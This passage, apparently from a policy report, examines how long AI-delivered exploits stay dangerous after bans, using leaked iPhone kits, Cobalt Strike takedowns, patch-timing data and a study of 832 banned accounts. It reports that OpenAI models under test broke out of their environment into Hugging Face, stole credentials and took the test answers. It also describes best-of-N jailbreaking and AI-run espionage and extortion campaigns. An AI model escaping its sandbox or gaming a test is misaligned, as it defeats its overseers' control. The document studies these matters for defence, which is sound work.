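If that account is correct, sending Williams to prison may have stopped the sale of more tools, but the criminals already using Coruna kept their copies. In November 2026, operators were still directing iPhones to Coruna from 3,821 Philippine casino websites, according to ThreatRoundup's *3,821 Philippine Casino Sites Hide an iPhone Exploit Frame* (2026). In January 2024, 13 months before Google first saw the kit in use, Apple had patched one of the vulnerabilities it depended on.

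### DarkSword's public leak

DarkSword is a newer kit that targets iPhones running iOS 18.4 to 18.7. Like Coruna, it had a few users at first, including customers of a Turkish surveillance company and the same suspected Russian group. Google and others described it publicly in March 2026. About a week later, someone posted a version on GitHub.

The security company iVerify estimated that around 270 million devices were vulnerable at the time, according to Hackread's *DarkSword iPhone Exploit Leaked Online, Hundreds of Millions at Risk*. Earlier attackers had needed compromised websites and coordinated infrastructure, but the leak made attacks much easier, Jungco (2026) reported in *New 'DarkSword' Leak Puts Millions of iPhones at Risk After Initial Attack*. The leak also let people study the code. Pazukhin and Avraham (2026) noted in *Three lessons from DarkSword* that the full source code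 of such a system is almost never available outside governments and spyware companies.

Attackers soon reused the leaked code, although the exact date of the first new attack is less clear than for EternalBlue. The leaked version was in broader use by early May, according to Schneier on Security's *DarkSword Malware* (2026). In the Russian-language *Код взлома айфонов, случайно попавший на GitHub*, Antipov (2026) reported that the internet-scanning company Censys had linked at least seven or eight independent groups to DarkSword by the end of July, about four months after the leak.

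Censys also compared the code on 100 websites. The parts that stole passwords were identical everywhere, but there were up to 14 versions of the files that chose an exploit for each version of iOS. This suggests that most of the new users were running the same tools with small changes. Nearly half of the sites had only decoy pages and no working exploits, so not every copy can be counted as a successful attack.

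More ambitious operators found new ways to bring victims to the kits. *DeadTag* (Helme, 2026) described a group that bought more than 660 expired web addresses that thousands of websites still contacted for old advertising or analytics code. This let the group run its own code on those sites without breaking into them. Helme cautiously estimated that the sites received 135 million visits a month. Most visitors saw nothing unusual and many of the others went to ordinary scams, but the group sent selected iPhone users to Coruna or a modified version of DarkSword.

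A separate group used online advertisements. Roshan and Stein (2026), in *MoldyRoost*, tied more than 480 advertising domains to it between May and November 2026. The group's code contained the names of two later kits, SilkPath and GhostWave. GhostWave reused DarkSword's loading program but was meant for phones already patched against DarkSword. Roshan and Stein did not find all of GhostWave's files, so they could not confirm everything it was designed to do.

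GhostWave shows how a leaked tool can remain useful after its original exploits stop working. Much of the work of building an exploit kit goes into delivering the exploits and controlling the phone afterwards, and an attacker can keep those parts and replace the exploits. Google's researchers similarly said that Coruna's users had acquired techniques they could adapt to new vulnerabilities.

iVerify's figures give some idea of how far the two kits have spread. As Smalley reported in November 2026, the company found 1.07 spyware infections for every 1,000 free scans by consumers, and about 75% of its detections involved criminals using Coruna or DarkSword. People who scan their phones may be unusually worried about them, so nobody should apply that infection rate to all iPhone owners. The 75% is more informative. Two years earlier, neither kit was on the market and governments were the main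 users of such spyware.

On November 30, 2026, WhatsApp said that over the coming weeks it would require everyone with a vulnerable version of iOS to update their phone. The Hacker News judged in *WhatsApp to Force iPhone Users to Update iOS* (2026) that the attacks behind this decision probably involved kits such as Coruna and DarkSword, though WhatsApp did not name them. WhatsApp cannot delete copies of an exploit, but it can make them less useful by refusing to serve people who haven't installed the patch. If the NSA or Microsoft had been able to do something similar in March 2017, WannaCry would have had far fewer victims.

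### Cobalt Strike, a partial exception

The history of Cobalt Strike is weaker evidence that a leaked tool can be recalled than it first appears. Security professionals use this commercial program, developed in 2012, to imitate an attack on a client's network. Criminals use cracked copies, which are pirated versions with the license checks removed. According to Microsoft, attackers used one against Ireland's health service in 2021 and took over more than 80% of its IT system. Microsoft also reported attempts to infect about 1.5 million devices with cracked copies over two years.

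In April 2023, Microsoft, Fortra (the company that owns Cobalt Strike) and Health-ISAC (a health-sector security group) began legal and technical action against the cracked copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) described this as larger and more complex than the company's earlier efforts, which had targeted the servers controlling a particular family of malware. Two years later, Fortra's *Cobalt Strike Takedown Effort Cuts Cracked Versions by 80%* (2025) reported that the effort had reduced cracked versions by that amount.

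An 80% reduction is impressive, and nothing comparable happened with EternalBlue. But The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* and a report by Cybersecurity Dive both took the number from Fortra, which sells the genuine product and helped run the campaign. Fortra described the copies as "in circulation," but TechTarget's wording, "observed in the wild," is more accurate because nobody can count the files on criminals' disks.

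The cracked copies were visible because Cobalt Strike needs a server that stays online. After breaking into a network, an attacker uses this server to send commands to the infected computers and receive data from them. Investigators can search the internet for such servers, check whether each one is running a cracked copy, and ask the hosting company to shut it down. Fortra and its partners automated much of this process, and Fortra credited the automation with reducing the attackers' "dwell time" in the United States to less than a week. "Dwell time" here appears to mean how long a detected copy stayed in operation.

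The number of servers online at any moment is roughly the number criminals start each day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts. If criminals start 10 a day and each lasts 30 days, about 300 are online. If investigators shut each one down after six days, that number falls by 80%, to about 60. But criminals are still starting 10 servers a day, and nobody has deleted any of the stolen copies of the program.

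This probably doesn't explain Fortra's whole result, and Fortra hasn't said that it does. Some criminals may have given up or switched tools because constantly replacing servers is a nuisance. Shortening the servers' lives still helps, because an attacker who loses contact with a victim's network after six days may not have time to finish the attack. But the 80% figure measures a drop in the use that investigators could see, which is different from a recall.

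DarkSword's operators have also had to keep servers online. At the end of July 2026, Censys searched for the login page these servers share and found seven of them, in Hong Kong, Japan and the United States. Five had not existed a week earlier. A takedown process that took a week would have had trouble keeping up.

The campaign against Cobalt Strike therefore extends the rule that revocation reaches whatever still depends on the provider's servers. A takedown can reach whatever depends on anyone's servers, if investigators can find them and the hosting company cooperates. A takedown would not have helped the dental practice in the earlier example if Adrian ran his exploit once from his laptop and copied what he wanted.

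### How far the analogy with AI outputs holds

EternalBlue and the iPhone kits became famous because they did a great deal of damage. Leaks that do no harm are rarely named or documented in detail, so these cases show how quickly a leaked exploit can do harm and how long it can keep doing it, but not how often leaks lead to harm.

The Shadow Brokers' other tools are a slightly fairer sample, because the group released them together regardless of how harmful each would turn out to be. Criminals adapted several and sold them on underground forums, but a month after the leak researchers told Fortune that these seemed less damaging than WannaCry. At the least harmful end of the range, the list of package names that Churilov accidentally published led to no detectable increase in misuse.

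The leaked exploits were also unusually good. Professional teams had written and tested them, and Coruna's came with extensive documentation in English. An AI model's output may work only on the system the user described, or may not work at all. A single saved answer is therefore not necessarily equivalent to a government exploit, although the gap could narrow as models improve, and a user who still has access can ask for corrections.

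The largest difference between the two cases is how many people receive the material. The Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue to everyone, while a chatbot gives its answer to one user, who may never share it. Suppose each person who has a file passes it, on average, to *m* others who do not have it. If *m* is less than 1, the expected number of people who ever have the file, counting the first, is 1/(1 − *m*). That is two people when *m* = 0.5 and 10 when *m* = 0.9. If *m* is more than 1, the file may keep spreading until everyone who wants it has it. A single public post makes the file available to everyone without any of this person-to-person sharing.

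The two iPhone kits loosely fit this pattern. Google saw three groups use Coruna over most of a year while it was being passed on privately, whereas at least seven or eight used DarkSword within about four months of its public leak. But the comparison is weak. Private users try to avoid being seen, so Google may have missed some of Coruna's, and by 2026 criminals had more experience making money from such kits.

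Private delivery also puts defenders at a disadvantage because they may not know the exploit exists. The NSA used EternalBlue for years while the vulnerability stayed open on every Windows computer, including those of Americans. Google first captured Coruna more than a year before reporting it publicly. According to iVerify, the owners of phones infected with Coruna or DarkSword received no threat notification from Apple. By contrast, security companies published advice and updated their products within days of the Shadow Brokers' leak.

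So an exploit that one user gets from a chatbot will probably have fewer victims than one leaked publicly, but each victim may take longer to discover what happened. Which is worse depends partly on whether the vulnerability already has a patch. The one Adrian exploited did, so the dental practice could protect itself despite his secrecy. If a model had found a new vulnerability for him, nobody could have written a patch until someone else noticed it.

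An AI company that keeps records of its users' conversations may be better placed than the NSA was in one respect, because a reviewer who bans an account can read exactly what the model delivered and tell the maker of the vulnerable software the same day. The NSA's warning gave Microsoft time to publish a patch a month before the leak. An AI company that discovers the misuse only after the user has run the exploit can't give that head start, but its warning can still help protect people who haven't yet been attacked.

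## How long a delivered output stays dangerous

Adrian's exploit still worked three weeks after his ban, but only against offices that had not installed the patch. Each office that installed it made his copy a little less useful, although the file had not changed. An output can also become more dangerous after delivery, for example if its holder finds a missing part elsewhere.

How long a delivered output stays dangerous depends mostly on four properties. The first is capability gain, which is how much the output lets its holder do beyond what other available tools and sources already allow. The second is completeness, or whether the holder has a whole solution or only part of one. The third is whether the holder needs further help from the model, and the fourth is whether a countermeasure exists, such as a patch or a vaccine.

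### Missing pieces and further help

Lewis and colleagues compared biological information to a puzzle. A piece is less hazardous when many of the others are still unknown, and the hardest pieces to find are the most hazardous. The hardest piece to find may be a practical skill rather than a research result.

Help with the hardest step of a project raises someone's chance of finishing more than help with an easier step. Suppose a project has five steps, and someone attempting it has a 90% chance of completing each of the first four but only a 10% chance of completing the last. Their chance of finishing is 0.9^4 × 0.1, or 6.6%. If a chatbot gives them one of the easier steps, that rises to 7.3%. If it gives them the hard one, it rises to 66%.

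An incomplete output can become more dangerous after delivery, because a user who has everything except the hard step can keep the files and wait for somebody to publish that step. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommended considering how hazardous a piece of information is likely to become, for instance if it relies on a laboratory technique that will soon be much cheaper.

Revoking access has the most effect on outputs that need the model to work. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of a year of investigations by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, mentions two malware families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, that query language models while they run. If such a program relies on a hosted model, the provider can disable part of it without touching the victim's computer. Adrian's exploit didn't need a model to run. Many outputs fall in between, such as a program that works on one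 server but needs adjusting for the next.

A banned user can take an unfinished program to a different model. Poireault (2026) reports in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that the UK AI Security Institute estimated open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading ones in cyber capability, down from six to ten months. Someone who loses access to a leading model halfway through an exploit may therefore need to wait only about half a year for a similarly capable model that nobody can take away from them.

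### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores. The first axis is capability gain, and a zero there ends the assessment at level 0. Anthropic lowers this score if only some of the outputs work and the attacker needs expertise to identify the ones that do. Breadth measures how many targets or tasks the technique works on. Ease of weaponization covers how much effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and discoverability covers how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

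*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated 4, while a website attack that appears in common tutorials is rated 0.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021, to illustrate how a jailbreak's severity changes over time. If someone had tricked a model into finding the vulnerability that month, before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have rated as severe. Today the same jailbreak would rate zero even though the model does the same thing, because the vulnerability is famous and attackers could find it with any scanner.

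A zero rating for Log4Shell means only that the model gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get. Log4Shell is still dangerous, because an exploit for it works on a server whose owner never installed the patch. Capability gain is a good guide to how much harm a provider could prevent by withholding an output, but the harm someone can do with a copy also depends on how many targets are still vulnerable.

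An output can become more dangerous even as it gives its holder less of an advantage over other attackers. When the Shadow Brokers published the EternalBlue exploit, the danger to everyone else rose sharply, but anyone who already had a private copy lost that advantage overnight.

The draft is meant for judging jailbreaks, so breadth and discoverability mostly concern what other users might obtain next. They matter much less to someone harmed by a file the provider has already delivered. A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, even if that vulnerability is catastrophic.

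Anthropic allows for this by letting assessors raise the rating above the total, but not lower it. They may raise it if a single output is severe enough to require a response by itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software. They may also do so if developers have no quick way to fix the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. The rule about a single severe output is probably the most useful part of the draft for outputs already delivered, because one file can be enough to do the damage.

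### Countermeasures that leave the copies alone

A patch works whether or not anyone finds the attacker's copy of the exploit. Replacing a stolen password or digital key works the same way, because the thief's copy no longer opens anything. The owner can often do this within minutes if they know about the theft.

Neither measure undoes what an intruder did beforehand. For this reason, CISA (2026), in a June directive, told US federal agencies to check in certain cases whether someone had broken in before they installed a patch.

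Warning likely targets can help even when there is no patch. If the dental practice had known that someone was about to attack its file server, it could have disconnected the server from the internet for a few days.

With biological outputs, defenders can also intervene when a project needs physical materials. Someone with written instructions for making a dangerous virus may still need to order DNA from a manufacturer. Many manufacturers compare orders with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If the manufacturer refuses the order, the instructions are much less useful, even though the customer still has them. The main weaknesses are that some manufacturers don't screen orders and that comparing orders with known dangers may miss a new one.

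Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) made the general case for such measures in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argued that restricting who has an AI capability becomes harder as more developers acquire it, and that these restrictions block beneficial uses as well as harmful ones. They therefore wanted societies to reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread, by avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and remedying their effects.

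In Adrian's case, fear of prosecution might have stopped him from attacking anyone, and the patch would have blocked the attack. If he had encrypted the practice's records, the dentists could have restored them from an offline backup. Backups are the most general of these protections, because they work even against an exploit nobody has heard of. But they are an inefficient way to deal with one known attacker, since thousands of practices have to keep them in case Adrian attacks.

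### What a provider's records can add

Defenders usually need to know what an attacker has before they can choose a countermeasure. A provider's records of a banned account may contain exploits, stolen passwords and the names of intended victims. If the provider passes this information on, the owner of a stolen password can change it, and a company named in the records can look for intruders on its network. The provider can also search other accounts for the same material.

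The records show what a user received but not what the user did with it. Adrian told the chatbot that he was testing his employer's network and never mentioned the dental practice, so the provider could not have known to warn the practice. It could have told the server's maker that someone had a working exploit, which would have given the maker a good reason to contact customers who hadn't installed the month-old patch.

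Without a provider's help, a victim may not be able to trace an attack to its source. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. The models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face worked out from its logs that an AI agent had stolen credentials and moved through several of its internal systems, but it could not tell which model was responsible (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI identified its own models five days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

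This case was unusually easy for OpenAI because it was running the models itself. To trace a customer's attack, it might have to search an enormous number of conversations.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze its logs with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack commands, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A provider that sends technical evidence to a victim may therefore also need to give the victim access to a model that will analyze it.

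A provider that deletes conversations after 90 days can't look up an exploit it delivered 100 days ago. Victims have the same problem with their logs. Kutscher reports that some intruders stay in a network for nearly 400 days, so a victim who keeps logs for the usual 90 days may never learn how the intruders got in.

### How quickly attackers exploit and organizations patch

The remaining danger of a software exploit depends mainly on how many targets have installed the patch by the time an attacker is ready to use the exploit. Several organizations measure either how quickly targets install patches or how quickly attackers are ready.

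Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Google's figures for the average time from a patch's release to the exploitation of the vulnerability it fixes. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, used data from the security company VulnCheck to measure the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its first known exploitation.

On patching, CyberScoop covered Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which included more than 13,000 organizations. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data that the security company Qualys supplied for that study. Poireault reported on a separate analysis by the credit-rating company Moody's.

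| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to exploitation (Help Net Security) | 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 | −7 days in 2025 |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation (Garrity) | 120 days in 2025 | 80 days in the first half of 2026 |
| Median time to patch a vulnerability fully (CyberScoop) | 32 days in Verizon's 2025 study | 43 days in its 2026 study |
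| Known exploited vulnerabilities still open after 28 days (Abbasi) | 27% in 2024 | 35% in 2025 |
| Median time to patch a known exploited vulnerability (Poireault) | | 87 days, on data from February 2026 |

Google's negative average includes vulnerabilities that attackers were exploiting before any patch existed. A few of these can make the average negative even when attackers exploit most vulnerabilities after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit three vulnerabilities 20 days after the patch and a fourth 90 days before it, the average is −7.5 days. Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 23% of the vulnerabilities in the VulnCheck data on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025.

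These figures also leave out the great majority of vulnerabilities, which nobody is known to have exploited. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck found 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period.

The patching figures differ partly because the sources start counting at different times. Moody's counts from the public disclosure of a vulnerability and Verizon from its detection. Abbasi gives a much shorter median of nine days from detection to closure, probably because that median covers individual instances of a vulnerability, whereas Verizon measures until the vulnerability is fully patched. The nine-day median held steady in 2025, so Abbasi attributes the growing backlog to a larger workload rather than less effort. Qualys sells tools for managing this workload, but its explanation is consistent with the other figures.

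By most of these measures, a working exploit for a newly patched vulnerability will have plenty of targets for weeks. Some targets stay vulnerable for much longer. Abbasi found that 9% of instances, about 47 million, remained open with no prospect of being closed soon.

### The effect of AI on both times

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly AI can turn a patch into an exploit in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability that some users haven't patched. They gave 18 Firefox security patches to Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model. It wrote its first working exploit in just under an hour and had eight after about 12 hours. Mozilla had posted the first of those fixes in its public source code 18 days before it released the updated browser, so an attacker could have had the exploit for most of that time while ordinary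 users had no update to install.

The model also produced eight full exploits from 21 Windows patches, at an average usage cost of about $2,000 each. Human experts used to be much slower. Mandiant found in 2020 that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 such vulnerabilities.

These were laboratory tests. The Firefox exploits worked on one component of the browser, not the whole program, and a real attacker would also have to find victims and avoid detection. Even so, Xiao and colleagues tested the step that had previously required the rarest expertise.

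A campaign that began on August 31, 2026 suggests that AI can manage the other steps too. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article in an investment firm's newsletter, describes one person who used several hundred AI agents to attack a print-management program. The agents wrote exploits for two vulnerabilities disclosed four days earlier and broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting work. They compromised 395 organizations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model, so no provider could have stopped the campaign by revoking access to the model.

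Greig (2026) reported in *Google* that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The researchers thought attackers might be finding it easier to use AI on published patches than to discover new vulnerabilities. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reported in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that in November Google found an AI framework built for this purpose.

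Garrity is more skeptical. In the first half of 2026, attackers were exploiting about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in the comparison figures for 2024 and 2025. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all vulnerabilities. Kutscher also wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

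Most of the reassuring data is fairly old by AI standards. Garrity's data ends in June 2026, two months before the attack on the print-management program. The Verizon study covers incidents only up to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. AI can clearly shorten the time to exploitation, and did so in at least one large campaign, but it may have had little effect on the typical attack before mid-2026.

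There is less evidence that AI has made patching faster, though it has given software makers more to patch. Garrity (2026), in *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, tracked 1,611 AI-discovered findings and counted only 27 released patches by July 21.

Some organizations have responded by changing their schedules. Xiao and colleagues note that Mozilla now releases its smaller Firefox updates about once a week instead of once a month. CISA's June directive gives federal agencies between 3 and 60 days to fix a vulnerability, depending on the risk, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

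### Adrian's exploit and 1,000 offices

Suppose 1,000 offices use the file server that Adrian attacked, and they install the patch at roughly the rate in Abbasi's data. Ninety never install it. Among the other 910, the number still exposed halves every 15.5 days. After *t* days, 90 + 910 × 2^(−*t*/15.5) offices are still exposed. At 28 days that is 350 offices, which matches Abbasi's 35%.

| Days after the patch | Exposed offices | Exposed offices if the 910 patch twice as fast |
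|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 922 |
| 7 | 755 | 577 |
| 30 | 328 | 152 |
| 58 | 158 | 95 |

Adrian obtained his exploit about 30 days after the patch and used it about 58 days after. In those four weeks, the number of offices he could have attacked fell from 328 to 158. The dental practice was one of the 90 that would have stayed vulnerable however long he waited.

If a model had written the exploit the day after the patch, Adrian would have had 960 possible targets, almost three times as many as on day 30. Patching twice as fast would reduce that only to 922, because hardly anyone would have had time to install the patch. Faster patching would still be worthwhile, since most of the offices would be exposed for half as long.

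The example is probably optimistic. Abbasi counts from the day CISA lists a vulnerability as already exploited. That may be long after the patch, and a listing tends to make organizations hurry. Moody's found a longer median of 107 days for vulnerabilities with no evidence of exploitation.

### Biological countermeasures

A software maker can send the same patch to millions of computers, but there is no equivalent for people. Scientists have to develop a vaccine or drug and test it for safety, and then manufacturers have to produce enough for everyone who needs it.

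Developing a vaccine or drug takes months even when it goes very well. The first widely tested COVID-19 vaccines won approval in Western countries in December 2020, about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That was exceptionally fast. Scientists identified the Ebola virus in 1976, but regulators in Europe and the United States did not approve a vaccine until 2019. The mousepox paper of 2001 encouraged work on drugs against smallpox, and the United States approved the first one in 2018.

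Biological knowledge can stay dangerous for much longer than an exploit for a vulnerability that already has a patch. Capability gain, meaning how much a chatbot adds to what people can find elsewhere, may be a poor guide to how long an output stays dangerous. If a dangerous laboratory method becomes public, the capability gain from a chatbot that explains it falls towards zero, but more people know how to do harm and there may be no treatment yet. For Log4Shell, by contrast, scanners and patches became available as the vulnerability became well known.

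The contrast with software has exceptions. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial control systems and medical devices may have fixed maintenance schedules or depend on their manufacturer for updates. An exploit for one of these could remain useful for years. A company can also stop a biological project by refusing to supply DNA, long before anyone has developed a vaccine.

### Warnings that spread the hazard

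A provider that finds a dangerous exploit in its records has to decide whom to warn, and attackers may learn from the warning too. Warnings posed this problem before AI. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan took the Geneva protocols' public rejection of biological weapons as a sign that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. Japan went on to develop and use them in the Second World War.

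AI has made vague warnings about software vulnerabilities more dangerous. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch was available, "just by knowing roughly what it was about." Open-source projects often discuss a vulnerability privately while they prepare a patch. If a rumor is enough for an attacker, one careless remark during that period could lead to an exploit before the patch is released.

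In October 2026, information about two critical vulnerabilities in the programming language PHP leaked before the patch was ready. Ezra and Zhang report that attackers were already trying to exploit them on Amazon's decoy servers 12 hours before the fix came out.

Lewis and colleagues suggested considering who the likely attackers are. If they are few and highly skilled, they probably already know about an easily discovered hazard, so a public warning mainly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, the same warning could reveal a hazard they would not have found alone. AI agents blur this distinction because they let unskilled attackers work out details that used to require an expert.

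The provider could first tell the software's maker privately about the flaw and wait for a patch before publishing anything. If it knows of a likely victim, it can advise them to disconnect a server without explaining the flaw. But the wait should be short, because the user who received the exploit already has all the details, and everyone else who runs the software is exposed until there is a patch.

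## What bans and model withdrawals have achieved

A provider can warn a software maker or ban a user only after somebody notices that the model has written an exploit. Filters that run while the model is answering catch some requests. The provider can learn of the rest only later, from its stored conversations or from a report by someone outside the company.

### How providers find misuse after delivery

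An offline classifier checks conversations after they have finished, which is too late to block an answer, but it can compare many requests from the same account. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which a user sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one works. If each version independently had a 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, a user who sent 300 would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A single version might look like an odd request from a confused customer, but 300 from the same account show a deliberate attempt.

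After software flags an account, investigators can read its conversations and look for related accounts. This is slower than automated flagging, but attackers and security testers often ask for the same code, and a person who reads the whole conversation has a better chance of telling them apart.

Other companies, independent researchers and victims can also report misuse. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Fable 5, an Anthropic model released only days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, and began setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. Victims are less able to help because they may not know whose model was used. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face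 could tell that an AI agent was responsible but not whose it was.

Both offline classifiers and investigators need stored conversations. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, and began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. It already stored consumers' conversations, so the change affected organizations that had arranged for the company to store nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned these customers that the rule overrode their existing agreements and that they could not opt out.

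Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read the stored conversations, for example after an automated flag, and records each viewing in a log that the reviewers can't alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company announced an alternative for businesses in September 2026. Anthropic said this would protect their data as well as if it stored nothing, while still letting it police misuse. Anthropic's *API and data retention* still lists 30 days as the rule for later models, including Fable 5.2, unless the company expressly authorizes an exception.

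Keeping records for thirty days is enough to catch most patterns that emerge within a few weeks, but not an exploit that its holder saves for later. Adrian attacked the dental practice 28 days after he obtained his first program. If nobody had flagged his account, a provider with this rule would have had two days left to find the record.

### Warnings, suspensions and bans

A provider that finds misuse can usually choose between a warning, a temporary suspension and a ban. A warning is reasonable for someone who may not have understood the rules, but it gives a real attacker a reason to save everything and be more careful. A suspension stops new outputs during an investigation, and a ban closes the account permanently. In a serious case, the provider can ban the account without a warning or suspension first.

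Suspending an account before investigating has an advantage because a provider can restore the account on Monday but can't take back the program that Adrian obtained on Saturday.

The drawback of automatic suspension is that flags are often wrong. If one flagged account in 20 belongs to an attacker, suspension interrupts 19 honest customers for each attacker it stops, and some of those customers may be security staff handling an emergency. Automatic suspension therefore makes most sense when a flag is unusually reliable or the possible output is unusually dangerous.

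### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) probably provides the best public evidence on what banned users were doing. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's threat investigators had identified the accounts.

These were only some of the accounts that Anthropic banned that year. Guru and colleagues chose the ones with enough detail to classify, so the percentages cover only well-documented misuse and probably exclude many people whom the company banned after one or two requests.

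For each account, the researchers summarized what the user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They recorded 13,873 actions involving 482 different techniques. That is about 17 actions per account, and the median account used 16 different techniques, so the researchers seem to have counted each technique roughly once per account, whether the user asked for help with it once or 200 times. The figures therefore can't show how many harmful outputs any user obtained before the ban.

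The table lists four of the uses the researchers found. The last column is an inference from the kind of help involved, and they did not measure it.

| Use of the model | Share of accounts | What the user probably keeps after a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) | Any finished program |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% | The current disguise, until security software recognizes it |
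| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% | Finished scripts and any data already taken |
| Moving through a breached network | 6.5% (54 accounts) | Access already gained, but no further help from the model |

After a ban, someone who asked for malware can still run the finished program, because it works without the model. But someone who relies on the model to find a way from one computer to the next, inside a network they don't understand, loses that help as soon as the provider closes the account.

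Some users had the model both write malware and help them move through a network, but at least 506 of the 832 accounts (61%) used it for malware and not to move through a network. So most of these users probably already had something they could keep using when they were banned. About 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Adrian had to save his exploit from a chat window, but Claude Code can save each program directly to the user's computer as it works.

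This probably makes bans look a little weaker than they are. Not all malware works, and some of it needs repair before each attack. Security software is also updated to recognize malicious programs, and a banned user can't use the same account to disguise them again. Threat analysts told CyberScoop that hackers increasingly build custom tools for each attack (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). An attacker who works this way needs a model again for the next victim.

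Guru and colleagues also found a small shift during the year towards requests for help during attacks. Requests for help with finding user accounts inside a victim's system rose by 8.9% between the first and second halves of the year, while requests in the broader category that includes writing malware fell by 12%. If this shift continues, bans will interrupt more attacks, as long as attackers can't quickly switch to another model.

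The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers acknowledged that better detection might explain part of the increase. They designed the score to pick up users who had built working malware even if there was no sign that anyone had used it, so it doesn't measure damage.

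Users' skill did not reliably indicate their risk. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, reports an average of about 16 techniques for the least skilled users and 20 for the most skilled. A provider that investigated only users who seemed expert would have missed many of the people the model helped most.

Guru and colleagues did not measure harm after the bans, and their data can't show how many users ran the malware they had obtained, opened another account or gave up. The study also covers only Anthropic's models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya noted that sophisticated attackers may use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so the study probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing.

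Anthropic could follow up on at least some of the malware by giving security companies a digital fingerprint of each program it found in a banned account. The companies could count how often each program appeared on victims' computers before and after the ban. They would miss programs that the user had altered, but even a rough count would be more informative than the number of closed accounts.

### Two campaigns from 2025

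Two campaigns that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 show how much an attacker can do before a ban. In August, Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal operation it labeled GTG-2002 had used Claude Code to steal personal data from organizations and threaten to publish it unless they paid. In November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) described a second operation, GTG-1002, which Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

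| | Extortion (GTG-2002) | Espionage (GTG-1002) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | July or August 2025, exact day not published | Mid-September 2025 |
| Ban | By late August 2025 | Over about ten days, as investigators identified accounts |
| What the attackers had already done | Attacked at least 17 organizations, stolen sensitive records and demanded ransoms | Broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries |

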